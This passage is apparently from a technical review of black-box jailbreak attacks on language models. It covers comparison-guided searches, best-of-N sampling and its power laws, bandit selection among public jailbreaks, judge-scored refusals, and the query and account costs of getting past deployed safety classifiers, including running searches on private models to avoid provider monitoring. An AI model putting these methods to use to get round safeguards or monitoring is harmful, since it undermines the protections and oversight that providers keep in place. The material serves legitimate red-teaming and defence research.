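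It is also unclear how much the comparisons contributed. Five comparisons provide at most five bits of information. By the counting argument, five bits are enough for reliable success only if at least one candidate in 32 already works, in which case blind guessing would take 32 queries or fewer on average. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with one that did no search and one that used log-probabilities, but not with one that tried random variations and ignored the target's answers. In He and colleagues' experiments, such variations succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B within 100 calls.

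The strong starting templates explain only part of the speed. With random suffixes instead, the attack on Llama-3.1-70B took 16.6 queries on average, barely more than before. But on Claude Sonnet 3.5, the success rate fell from 100% to 78% and the average rose from 12.5 queries to 27.9.

The starting success rates are uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo complied with 54% of requests before any search here, but with 28% in Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments, which used the same requests and were the source of the templates. The judge models may explain the difference, because Zhang's team used two smaller models and counted any reply that a judge considered harmful. The sample of 50 requests is also small enough for chance to matter, so the 40% for Claude Sonnet 4 is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 54%.

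The table also omits GPT-4o mini, on which the attack failed completely. The model consistently refused to compare jailbreak prompts, which left the attacker with no signal. Zhang and colleagues suggest training other models to refuse such comparisons, though this could also make them refuse legitimate ones.

Other text-only attacks take similar numbers of queries. *Break Me If You Can* reports averages of 7.9 to 11.7 calls per successful jailbreak for three methods and cites 40 to 50 for a fourth. The targets and counting rules differ, so these figures don't show which kind of feedback is best.

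### Prompt injections and pictures

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is processing for someone else, such as a document to summarize. Zhang and colleagues ran 56 tests of this kind. On GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, comparisons and log-probabilities gave success rates within one test of each other, between 75% and 88%. On Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate was 75.0% with comparisons and 61.4% with log-probabilities, though the difference could be due to chance. On two Claude models, which offered no log-probabilities, comparisons roughly doubled the success rate, to 55.4% and 62.5%.

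The picture experiments are a more demanding test because no attack succeeded before the search and few reached a 100% success rate. The researchers used 57 pictures and allowed 1,000 queries for each.

| Target | Success with log-probabilities | Success with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.5% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.5% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.6% | 26.3% |
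| Llama-3.2-90B | 10.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.7% | 50.8% |

This search uses only the order of the scores, so exact comparisons would have given the same results as log-probabilities. Where comparisons did worse, the cause must be wrong answers or a difference between what the model was asked and what the log-probability measured. Wrong answers fully explain the result for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which always chose the first picture, even when the researchers swapped the two. Comparisons did better than scores for Llama-3.2-90B, which errors alone would not explain.

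These results agree with the theorems that only reliable comparisons are a good substitute for scores. But the experiment didn't vary the accuracy the attacker needed, so it can't show whether the number of queries grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

### Are more capable models easier to search?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack because they compare candidates better. The best evidence comes from the three Qwen models. As they get larger, the success rate with comparisons rises from 5.3% to 47.4%, even though the largest is the hardest to attack with log-probabilities. The success rate therefore rose because the larger models compared pictures better and so gave the attacker better feedback, not because they were easier targets in general. In the jailbreak experiments, Llama-3.1-70B also took fewer queries than the 8B model.

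The pattern is weaker elsewhere. With comparisons, the two Llama models in the picture test differ by only one picture out of 57. Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to jailbreak than Claude Sonnet 3.5, and altered pictures fooled GPT-5 mini less often than GPT-4o mini (35.1% against 50.8%). Developers usually change a model's safety training along with its capabilities, so better comparisons can make the search easier while stronger refusals make it harder. The claim is well supported only for how well models compare candidates, and mostly within one family of open models.

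Attacks with other kinds of feedback show no consistent trend either. Hayase and colleagues found that larger Vicuna models were harder to attack when the attacker had access to their gradients. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested a single persuasive message with no feedback or search. It succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

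Zhang and colleagues' paper is on the programme of ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but nobody seems to have published a replication of its jailbreak experiment on newer models.

### Stated confidence in newer models

An attacker can use a model's ratings to guide a search if they put prompts in the right order, even if the model is badly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it states a confidence of 80%. A model that always states half the true probability is badly calibrated, but it still ranks prompts correctly. Good calibration alone is not enough to guide a search, because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives every prompt the same rating.

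Recent results on calibration are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and guessing at random while stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, while five models scored worse than random guessing. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

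The range of values matters more for a search. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly stated either about 25% or more than 80%, much like the few values that Zhang's team saw. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and the answers it rated higher were more often correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but that reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, still state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

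A model can give a poor rating even when it has the information for a good one. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but the models' stated confidence followed a separate, almost perpendicular direction. Adjusting the internal activity made the stated numbers match the signal much better. A black-box attacker can't make this adjustment, but a developer who trained a model to report its confidence more accurately might also give attackers a more useful score.

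Most of these tests use factual questions, and a model that rates its answers accurately may still rate jailbreak prompts poorly or refuse to rate them. *RefusalBench* (2025) shows how much the reliability of a model's confidence depends on the task. Models had to decide whether a document contained enough information to answer a question. At its highest confidence level, Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 68.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 only 40.6%. If a newer model rated jailbreak prompts on ten usable levels, each reply could carry up to 3.3 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two prompts.

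## Experiments where the attacker learns only the outcome

An attacker who sees only successes and refusals can keep trying until an attempt works. If every try had the same chance of success $p$, this would take $1/p$ queries on average. In experiments, $p$ varies widely between requests, so some succeed within a few tries while others can take thousands. Attackers can also get more information from each outcome by learning which known jailbreak works best on the target, or by using a judge model to score the text of each refusal.

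### Ten thousand tries

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested the simplest kind of search. For each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of forbidden requests, they sent versions with small random changes to the text until the model gave a harmful answer or they had sent 10,000. No version depended on earlier replies, so the attack used the outcomes only to decide when to stop.

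With up to 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude Sonnet 3.5. A single unaltered request had worked on Sonnet only 0.6% of the time. Progress slowed sharply after the early tries. The success rate on Sonnet reached 41% after 100 tries, and the remaining 37 percentage points took up to 9,900 more.

Many of the successes depended on chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time, ranging from 15% to 46% depending on the model. But over 500 tries, randomly changing the request had 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of resending it unchanged.

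The success curves roughly followed

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of tries and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. When the success rate is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so that share falls as a power of $N$.

### Where the power law comes from

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* why this power law is puzzling. If each try at a request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent tries all fail is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially and therefore faster than any power of $N$. They checked the requests in Hughes and colleagues' data one by one and found the exponential decline in each. The power law appears only in the average over requests, and it comes from the way $p$ varies between them.

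Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. The shape $\alpha$ controls how many requests have a $p$ near zero, and a smaller $\alpha$ means more of them. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution gives the share still unbroken after $N$ tries:

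$$S(N) = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta+N-1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}\,dp} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The $N$ failures only raise the exponent of $(1-p)$, so both integrals have the same standard form and can be evaluated with the gamma function $\Gamma$, an extension of the factorial. For large $N$, the last ratio of gamma functions is close to $N^{-\alpha}$.

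A quick argument gives the same result. After $N$ tries, nearly all requests with $p$ well above $1/N$ have broken, and nearly all those with $p$ well below $1/N$ have not. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with $p$ below $1/N$, which for a Beta distribution is proportional to $(1/N)^\alpha$.

If $\alpha = 0.3$, making ten times as many tries roughly halves the unbroken share, since $10^{-0.3} \approx 0.5$. The table compares this with a case where every request has $p = 1\%$, with the unbroken shares set equal at 100 tries.

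| Tries per request | Unbroken if $p$ is always 1% | Unbroken if $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 18.3% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 9.2% |

To break 99% of requests, the attacker needs about 460 tries per request in the constant case and about 16 million in the other.

Feng and colleagues usually found $\alpha$ below 1. The average of $1/p$ over the requests is then infinite, because too many requests have a tiny $p$. An average query count from such an experiment therefore depends heavily on when the researchers stopped.

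The argument holds even if $p$ doesn't follow an exact Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears exactly when the density of $p$ near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$. This explains an exception in the 2024 data. Attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded for every request within the limit, so there was no group of requests that almost never worked, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

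### Forecasting from a few tries

A developer who wants to know what 10,000 tries would achieve could try to extrapolate from 100. Feng and colleagues extrapolated by fitting a Beta distribution to all the requests together. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for estimating each request's $p$ from its own successes. The simpler method treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as unbreakable, even though that result is compatible with a $p$ as high as 3%.

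Their fits also show why a test with few tries can rank attacks wrongly. On GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes did worse on the first try than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. He and colleagues' experiments had a similar crossover between five and 100 calls. (Feng and colleagues write that a small $\alpha$ makes risk grow quickly with $N$, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

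Extrapolating further is riskier. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) used 100 tries to predict the results of 10,000 on two small Qwen2.5 models, and found that the exponent rose from 0.1 after two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Biroli attributes this to the logarithm of $p$ following a bell curve across requests, which puts fewer requests near $p = 0$ than any Beta distribution does. Predictions of the unbroken share based on this curve were off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from Feng and colleagues' method were off by 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other. Most of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a black-box attacker can't do, but a test with random text changes found the same structure.

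If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a few tries makes the target look safer than it is. Earlier forecasts tended to err in that direction. Hughes and colleagues' predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates. Nine of Feng and colleagues' 12 main predictions were too low, two were too high and one was exact.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because some requests may have a $p$ of exactly zero for a given way of varying the prompt. No number of failures can distinguish zero from a very small chance.

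A related dispute concerns the far end of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive the more general form

$$S(N) \approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}.$$

The share of unbroken requests declines with an exponential factor if every request has at least a $1-e^{-\mu}$ chance of being broken on each try. Such a decline was reported for a strong attack on a small Llama model, but not for a stronger GPT model. Biroli argues that the factor can come from the length of the list of requests. Once only the hardest request on a finite list remains, the share remaining follows that request's own exponential curve. When Biroli tested random subsets of the list, the exponential part began later in the larger ones, as this explanation predicts. With 159 requests, the smallest share above zero that can remain is 0.6%, so a benchmark of that size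 can't show what happens below that level.

The bound in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is too favourable to attackers to hold for plain success rates. The paper states that the gap between repeated sampling and an ideal attacker is at most $D/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of tries and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal attacker's prompts and the sampled ones. If one prompt in a million works, $D$ is $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$, so after 101 tries the gap should be at most 0.14. But repeated sampling has only about a 0.01% chance of success by then, while the ideal attacker always succeeds, so the gap is nearly 1.

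### Learning which known jailbreak works

Many jailbreaks are public, so an attacker may only need to find out which of them works on the target. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. In each round, the attacker picks one of $n$ jailbreaks, applies it to a new request and learns only whether it worked. The attacker must divide the rounds between the jailbreak that looks best so far and others that might be better.

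Thompson sampling is a standard way to choose which jailbreak to try next. The attacker keeps a Beta distribution for each jailbreak's success rate, draws one random value from each distribution and uses the jailbreak with the highest value. The attacker then updates that jailbreak's distribution with the outcome. A jailbreak with few trials has a wide distribution, so its value is sometimes high enough for it to be tried again, while one that keeps failing is chosen less and less often.

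This takes fewer than $1/p$ queries for two reasons. First, the list contains many jailbreaks that work, because other people already did the long search for them. Of the 70 jailbreaks in the study, 16 worked on at least 60% of requests on average, so even a random pick succeeds at least about 14% of the time. Second, failures are informative, unlike in the Needle problem, because each one lowers the attacker's estimate of the success rate of a jailbreak they could use again.

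The attacker still needs many queries to tell similar jailbreaks apart. If one works 70% of the time and another 60%, it takes about 120 tries of each to pick the better one with a 5% risk of error. For EXP3, another algorithm in the study, a standard theorem limits the average shortfall from the best single jailbreak to about $2.6\sqrt{n\ln n/T}$ after $T$ rounds with $n$ jailbreaks. With 70 jailbreaks and 9,036 rounds, this limit is 48 percentage points, which is too loose on its own to show that EXP3 performs well.

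The experiments went much better than that. Shukla and colleagues tested all 70 jailbreaks on 11,279 requests and 15 open models, which meant judging about 12 million replies. An attacker would need far fewer queries. The bandit algorithms learned from 9,036 per model, one for each training request, whereas testing every jailbreak on those requests would take 632,520. The researchers then applied what the algorithms had learned to 1,239 new requests. With one jailbreak per request, Thompson sampling succeeded 37 percentage points more often than random selection. With five jailbreaks per request, the best average success rate was 97%.

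For comparison with that figure, the models answered about 44% of the requests with no jailbreak, and the best single jailbreak reached 73%. When given only the ten worst jailbreaks, several algorithms still succeeded about half the time, compared with 20% for random picks, but this is only slightly better than sending the request unaltered. The clearest benefit was on gpt-oss-20b, where Thompson sampling reached 49% and a jailbreak that did well on most other models reached 6%.

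The attacker may also not need a bandit algorithm. With the same 9,036 queries, an attacker could test each jailbreak on 129 requests and keep the best. Shukla and colleagues object that the order of the requests can mislead this method. They searched for an order with this effect and found one in which the method chose a jailbreak that worked only 5.1% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. An attacker could avoid this problem by shuffling the requests. Testing on 129 random requests would measure each jailbreak's success rate to within about 4 percentage points (one standard error), which is easily enough to reject one that almost never works.

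### Scoring the text of a refusal

A refusal in the model's own words usually gives the attacker more than one bit of information. The model may decline flatly, offer a safe alternative, answer a harmless version of the question, or start to comply and then stop. The attacker can create scalar feedback by having a judge model score how close each reply came to an answer. But if the target always refuses in the same words, every refusal gets the same score, and if a classifier blocks the exchange, there may be no reply to score.

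*Diagnose Before You Refine*, from October 2026, tested a judge that answers four questions about each reply in a single call. They cover whether the reply engages with the request and how relevant, specific and complete it is. The main score is

$$m = P(\text{engages}) \times \text{specificity},$$

with both factors between 0 and 1. Suppose one failed reply has values of 0.1 and 0.2, and another has 0.8 and 0.3. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.24. Both are failures under the paper's threshold of 0.7, but the attacker now knows which prompt to keep working on. The other answers help to show what to change.

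With ten queries to the target, this attack succeeded on an average of 84.4% of AdvBench requests across five open models, compared with 58.8% for PAIR and 72.6% for TAP, which explores several lines of rewriting at once. PAIR and TAP also use a judge. This attack also organizes its search differently, so the more detailed feedback may not account for the whole difference in success rates.

Increasing the number of queries from ten to 40 helped much less, raising the average only to 86.8%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the success rate rose only from 14% after five queries to 19% after ten and 31% after 40.

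The attacker also has to choose a threshold for accepting the judge's verdict and stopping. On the open models, a threshold of 0.5 gave 83.2% success with an average of 6.7 queries, and a threshold of 0.8 gave 90.6% with an average of 13.0. A threshold of 0.9 raised the average to 22.3 queries without improving the success rate further.

Judge-guided attacks sometimes succeed with little help from feedback. *LIAR* (2024), an earlier version of Beetham and colleagues' paper, attributed most of PAIR's successes on GPT-3.5 to the first batch of prompts, which the attacker's model writes before seeing any reply. In that experiment, PAIR worked largely as a repeated-sampling attack with good first guesses.

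### False successes

The more replies an attacker samples, the more likely a judge is to report a false success. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ tries is $1-(1-f)^N$. With $f = 0.1\%$, that chance is 63% after 1,000 tries. The judge in the bandit study classified 94.7% of a validation set correctly. If it wrongly flagged 5% of failures, then with five picks it would report a false success on about 23% of the requests where every jailbreak failed.

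*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) measured how often flagged replies are really harmful. People rated 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged, produced by five kinds of attack on four open models. They considered 1,437 harmful, or about 22%, even though they counted any reply that tried to comply, including those whose instructions would not work. The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.

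Four other judges did only slightly better than chance at sorting such replies. The sample left out the plain refusals that any judge recognizes, so this result doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary replies. But it is the relevant test for repeated sampling, in which a single flag counts as a success. Schwinn and colleagues found that sampling attacks like those Hughes and colleagues used benefited especially from false flags. They recommend multiplying reported success rates by the share of flags that are correct, and collecting several flagged replies per request.

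The choice of judge can change a query count by orders of magnitude. Biroli used two judges to score the same replies from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a blind check, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The hardest of 400 requests needed about 100 tries by the first judge's standard and about 20,000, estimated from a fitted curve, by the second's.

False flags can also make an attack look weaker. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand and reclassified the false ones as failures, but the search on those requests had already stopped. They think this explains why the success curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off.

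### Queries against computation

An attack that sends few queries may still need a lot of computation outside those queries. Beetham and colleagues timed three methods of writing adversarial suffixes, averaging the results over six target models. The methods were GCG, which needs the target's gradients; AdvPrompter, which first trains a language model to write suffixes; and LIAR, which samples suffixes from a small existing model without further training.

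| Attack | Setup time | Time to write one suffix | Success after 1 try | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 86.4% | not reported | not reported |
| AdvPrompter | 22 hours | 0.128 seconds | 46.0% | 73.4% | 87.0% |
| LIAR | 37 seconds | 0.078 seconds | 32.7% | 60.0% | 79.5% |

GCG does far better than LIAR when they are compared by number of tries, but LIAR can write 100 suffixes in about 8 seconds, while GCG takes 15 minutes to write one. GCG's single recorded try also leaves out the many times it runs the target model during those 15 minutes. An attacker without access to the target's internals would have to run GCG on another model and hope that the suffix also worked on the target.

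*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares four kinds of attack by the number of arithmetic operations each used. Attacks that rewrite prompts achieved more per operation than those that optimize them mathematically. The paper describes success with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. Feng and colleagues' power law has no ceiling below 100%, so the two formulas could fit the same early results but predict different success rates for a very large attack.

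Success also depends on how capable the attacker's own model is, as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) found in tests of more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. *Diagnose Before You Refine* held the number of target queries at ten and replaced the attacker's model, Mixtral-8x7B, with the older Vicuna-13B. TAP's success rate on one target fell from 76% to 32%, and that of the paper's own attack fell from 86% to 78%. The paper's attack also calls the attacker's model and the judge once for each target query, so an average of 8.9 target queries means about 27 model calls.

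A provider watching for suspicious accounts can see only the calls that reach its own service, and an attacker can run much of the search elsewhere. Shukla and colleagues ran the learning phase of their bandit attack on one model and used the result on another. Running EXP3's learning phase on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave 87% success on the 27-billion version, compared with 89% when it learned on the larger model directly. All 9,036 learning queries went to the smaller model, which an attacker can run privately. The method worked less well on a commercial system, where learning on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 21% success on Grok.

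## Deployed services: what they return and what searches have cost

OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models do not return log-probabilities, and Google has withdrawn them for its Gemini 3 models. All three companies normally return a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. An attacker therefore gets mainly text from these services, and often only a single bit per query from a safety classifier. Searches with so little feedback have still beaten well-defended systems, but they took hundreds of thousands of queries. How many of those queries the classifier flags may matter more to an attacker than the total.

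### What the services return in late 2026

| Models | Log-probabilities | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | None | Summary on request |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 per position, only with reasoning turned off | Summary on request |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | None | Summary on request |
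| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | None | Summary by default when the model reasons |
| Google: Gemini 3 series | None | Summary on request |
| Google: Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen, Neon | Not mentioned in the release notes | Not mentioned in the release notes |

OpenAI's interface still has a setting for log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Create a model response* says it takes a number from 0 to 20, which is the most tokens the service will list at each position. But *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they have turned reasoning off, which the company's strongest models don't allow. OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol among the models that reject requests to turn reasoning off. An attacker can therefore read log-probabilities from GPT-6 Sol or Luna when they answer without reasoning, but not from the stronger models.

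Anthropic has a service that lets software written for OpenAI run on Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that part of the reply empty. It also ignores logit bias, the setting researchers used on other services to recover hidden scores. Since Claude 4.7, callers can't lower the temperature to make replies more predictable.

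Google added log-probabilities to its Vertex AI service in July 2025, presenting them as a way to build more reliable applications (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). According to the software toolkit LangChain, Google's setting accepts 1 to 20 tokens per position. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests which had worked the day before returned an error. In another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a fault and was told that the service was working as intended and no longer returned log-probabilities for the 3.X models. Reports about the older Gemini 2.5 models conflict. Google's newer Interactions interface also lacks the setting, according to the user who started *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

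Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the features of three Gemini 4 models but do not mention log-probabilities, so it is less clear whether these models return them.

The companies also differ in how much reasoning a user can see. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, and that on newer models even the summary is off unless the developer asks for it. Google offers summaries of what it calls the model's raw thoughts. Google Cloud's *Thinking* also says users of its Agent Studio console can view the "full thinking process", but it's unclear whether that means the raw text.

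When a service blocks a request, the error may carry slightly more than one bit of information. OpenAI has separate error codes for biological risk and for misaligned behaviour by the model, and Anthropic's flagged refusals usually name a policy area.

### Why providers withdrew some outputs

Companies have said more about hiding reasoning than about hiding log-probabilities. Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". Several newer Claude models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning, and these refusals have their own category. OpenAI deletes saved reasoning when a conversation moves to another organization or to a less capable model. It describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

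Neither company says it hides reasoning to hinder jailbreak searches. Preventing competitors from copying the reasoning is a sufficient motive, and any protection against searches may be a side effect. The best evidence that visible reasoning shortens a search comes from Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment, which did not separate the effect of seeing the reasoning from the effect of the model producing it.

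The reply to J_Kvt did not explain why log-probabilities disappeared. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traced the change to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but could only speculate about the reason.

One possible explanation is technical. A model that reasons first has usually settled whether it will comply before it starts its answer. Suppose a prompt leads it to comply after 10% of its possible trains of thought. The log-probability of a compliant opening would be close to 0 after those trains of thought and very low after the rest. It would rarely be near −2.3, the natural logarithm of 10%. An attacker would learn little more from it than from seeing whether the model complied, and it would mislead a developer who read it as the model's overall confidence. This is an inference, and no provider has given it as the reason.

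### What successful searches have cost

In 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers, and *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Over seven days, four of them got harmful answers to the eight target questions, but participants as a whole found only one fully universal jailbreak.

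The totals of 3,700 hours and 300,000 chats are poor estimates of the effort a universal jailbreak takes, because they include everyone who failed, and many participants presumably tried the same ideas without knowing it. The successful participant must have used far less. One success is also too few to establish a rate. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, one in 300,000 chats would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 54,000 to one in 12 million.

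In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search using only one-bit answers had found universal jailbreaks for two deployed classifiers. The search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifier, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. The accounts used were exempt from bans.

These are the largest query counts for any successful jailbreak search described here, yet the bills were small, at about a twentieth of a cent per query for Anthropic's system and half that for OpenAI's. They exclude labour, which cost more. The institute, a British government body, spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Most of that work falls to the first attacker, since anyone who obtained working software would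 pay only for the queries. For this reason, the institute withheld some details and released no code.

The automated search took roughly two to three times as many queries as the public test had chats. These counts may be similar by coincidence, because a chat can contain several queries and the classifiers changed between the two. But the similarity suggests that one-bit feedback made the automated search long too.

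The institute's own experts work much faster than the public did. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the experts had broken every leading model they tested. Getting past the safeguards on biological misuse took them 5 hours, and other harmful content took 10 minutes. For some models, the time had risen 42-fold within six months, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. At the public test's average of 81 chats an hour, 7 hours would be about 570 chats, although experts may send queries at a very different rate.

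Seven hours is less than a five-hundredth of 3,700, so a crowd's total hours are a poor predictor of how long a practised attacker needs. In the terms used earlier, experts start with prompts whose success density $p$ is much higher. The ratio doesn't measure the value of expertise, though, because the two figures cover different targets and different standards of success.

Davies attributes the longer times to engineering work on safeguards. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks ($R^2 = 0.097$). Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of downloadable models can read every logit, but they can also remove separate safeguards, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

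### Why flags may cost more than queries

An attacker pays for every query, but the provider has a reason to act only on some of them. A query that a classifier flags leaves a record of an attempt to get forbidden material, and enough such records can close the account. An attacker who wants to continue then needs another account. If the search takes $N$ queries at a price of $c$ each and produces $F$ flags, and the provider closes an account after $b$ flags, the total cost is about

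$$Nc + \frac{F}{b}\,a,$$

where $a$ is the cost of replacing an account.

The institute did not publish how many of its queries were flagged, though Davies and colleagues describe the number as large. If half of the 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier were flagged, the proportion at which one-bit answers carry the most information, there would be 330,000 flags. If the provider closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts.

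| Flags before an account closes | Accounts needed | Cost at $5 per account | Account price at which accounts cost as much as queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | $1,650 | $1.00 |
| 100 | 3,300 | $16,500 | $0.10 |
| 10 | 33,000 | $165,000 | $0.01 |

The queries cost $330 in every row. With a limit of 100 flags, accounts cost more than queries if each one costs more than ten cents to replace. The $5 replacement cost is an invented figure, and the true cost depends on what a new customer has to provide. An account that requires only an email address may cost almost nothing, while one that requires identity documents costs more and could reveal the attacker's identity. OpenAI already asks some organizations to verify themselves before they can see summaries of its latest models' reasoning.

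The formula also explains why two searches of equal length can collect very different numbers of flags. An attacker who guesses blindly with $p$ equal to one in a million collects nearly a million flags on average. A search of the same length would collect 10,000 if the classifier flagged only one query in a hundred. Published experiments almost always report $N$ and almost never $F$, so their query counts can't be used to calculate how many flags the same search would collect on a monitored service.

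### Hiding, rounding and blurring scores

How much a provider gains by hiding log-probabilities depends on what other feedback the attacker can use. If the target reliably identifies the better of two prompts, the theorems for smooth functions predict only a logarithmic increase in queries, a factor of about 12 in the 1,000-dimensional example when constants are ignored. If the attacker sees only outcomes, the search can grow to $1/p$ queries.

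The evidence fits this dependence. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, comparisons were a good substitute for log-probabilities in jailbreak searches but usually a poor one in picture attacks, where some models' comparisons were unreliable. Hiding the model's log-probabilities also doesn't protect a separate classifier, because they don't show the classifier's score. The two classifiers in the February finding had never returned a score.

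Without log-probabilities, honest developers lose a useful way to decide when an automatic answer is reliable enough to use and when a person should check it. One developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had to remove this confidence scoring when moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, and asked whether anyone had an alternative. Developers can prompt a model to express its confidence in words, but many models do this badly.

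A provider could instead return less precise scores. If it added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each log-probability, an attacker would need about 271 queries for each of two prompts to recognize an improvement of 0.1 with a 1% risk of error. The number of queries grows with the square of the noise, as in the earlier theorems. But a tenfold improvement in probability raises the log-probability by 2.3, and one query per prompt would identify the better prompt more than 99.9% of the time. This noise would therefore badly slow a search that advances by many small improvements but hardly affect one that advances by a few large ones.

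The same noise would make the scores much less useful to honest users. A true probability of 50% would typically appear as anything from 30% to 82%. An application that makes thousands of decisions could tolerate some of this noise on average, but would get many individual cases wrong.

GPT-4 Turbo's log-probabilities were noisy when Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it, but their search still succeeded on nearly every request. They had no noise-free version for comparison, so their result doesn't show whether the noise affected the number of queries.

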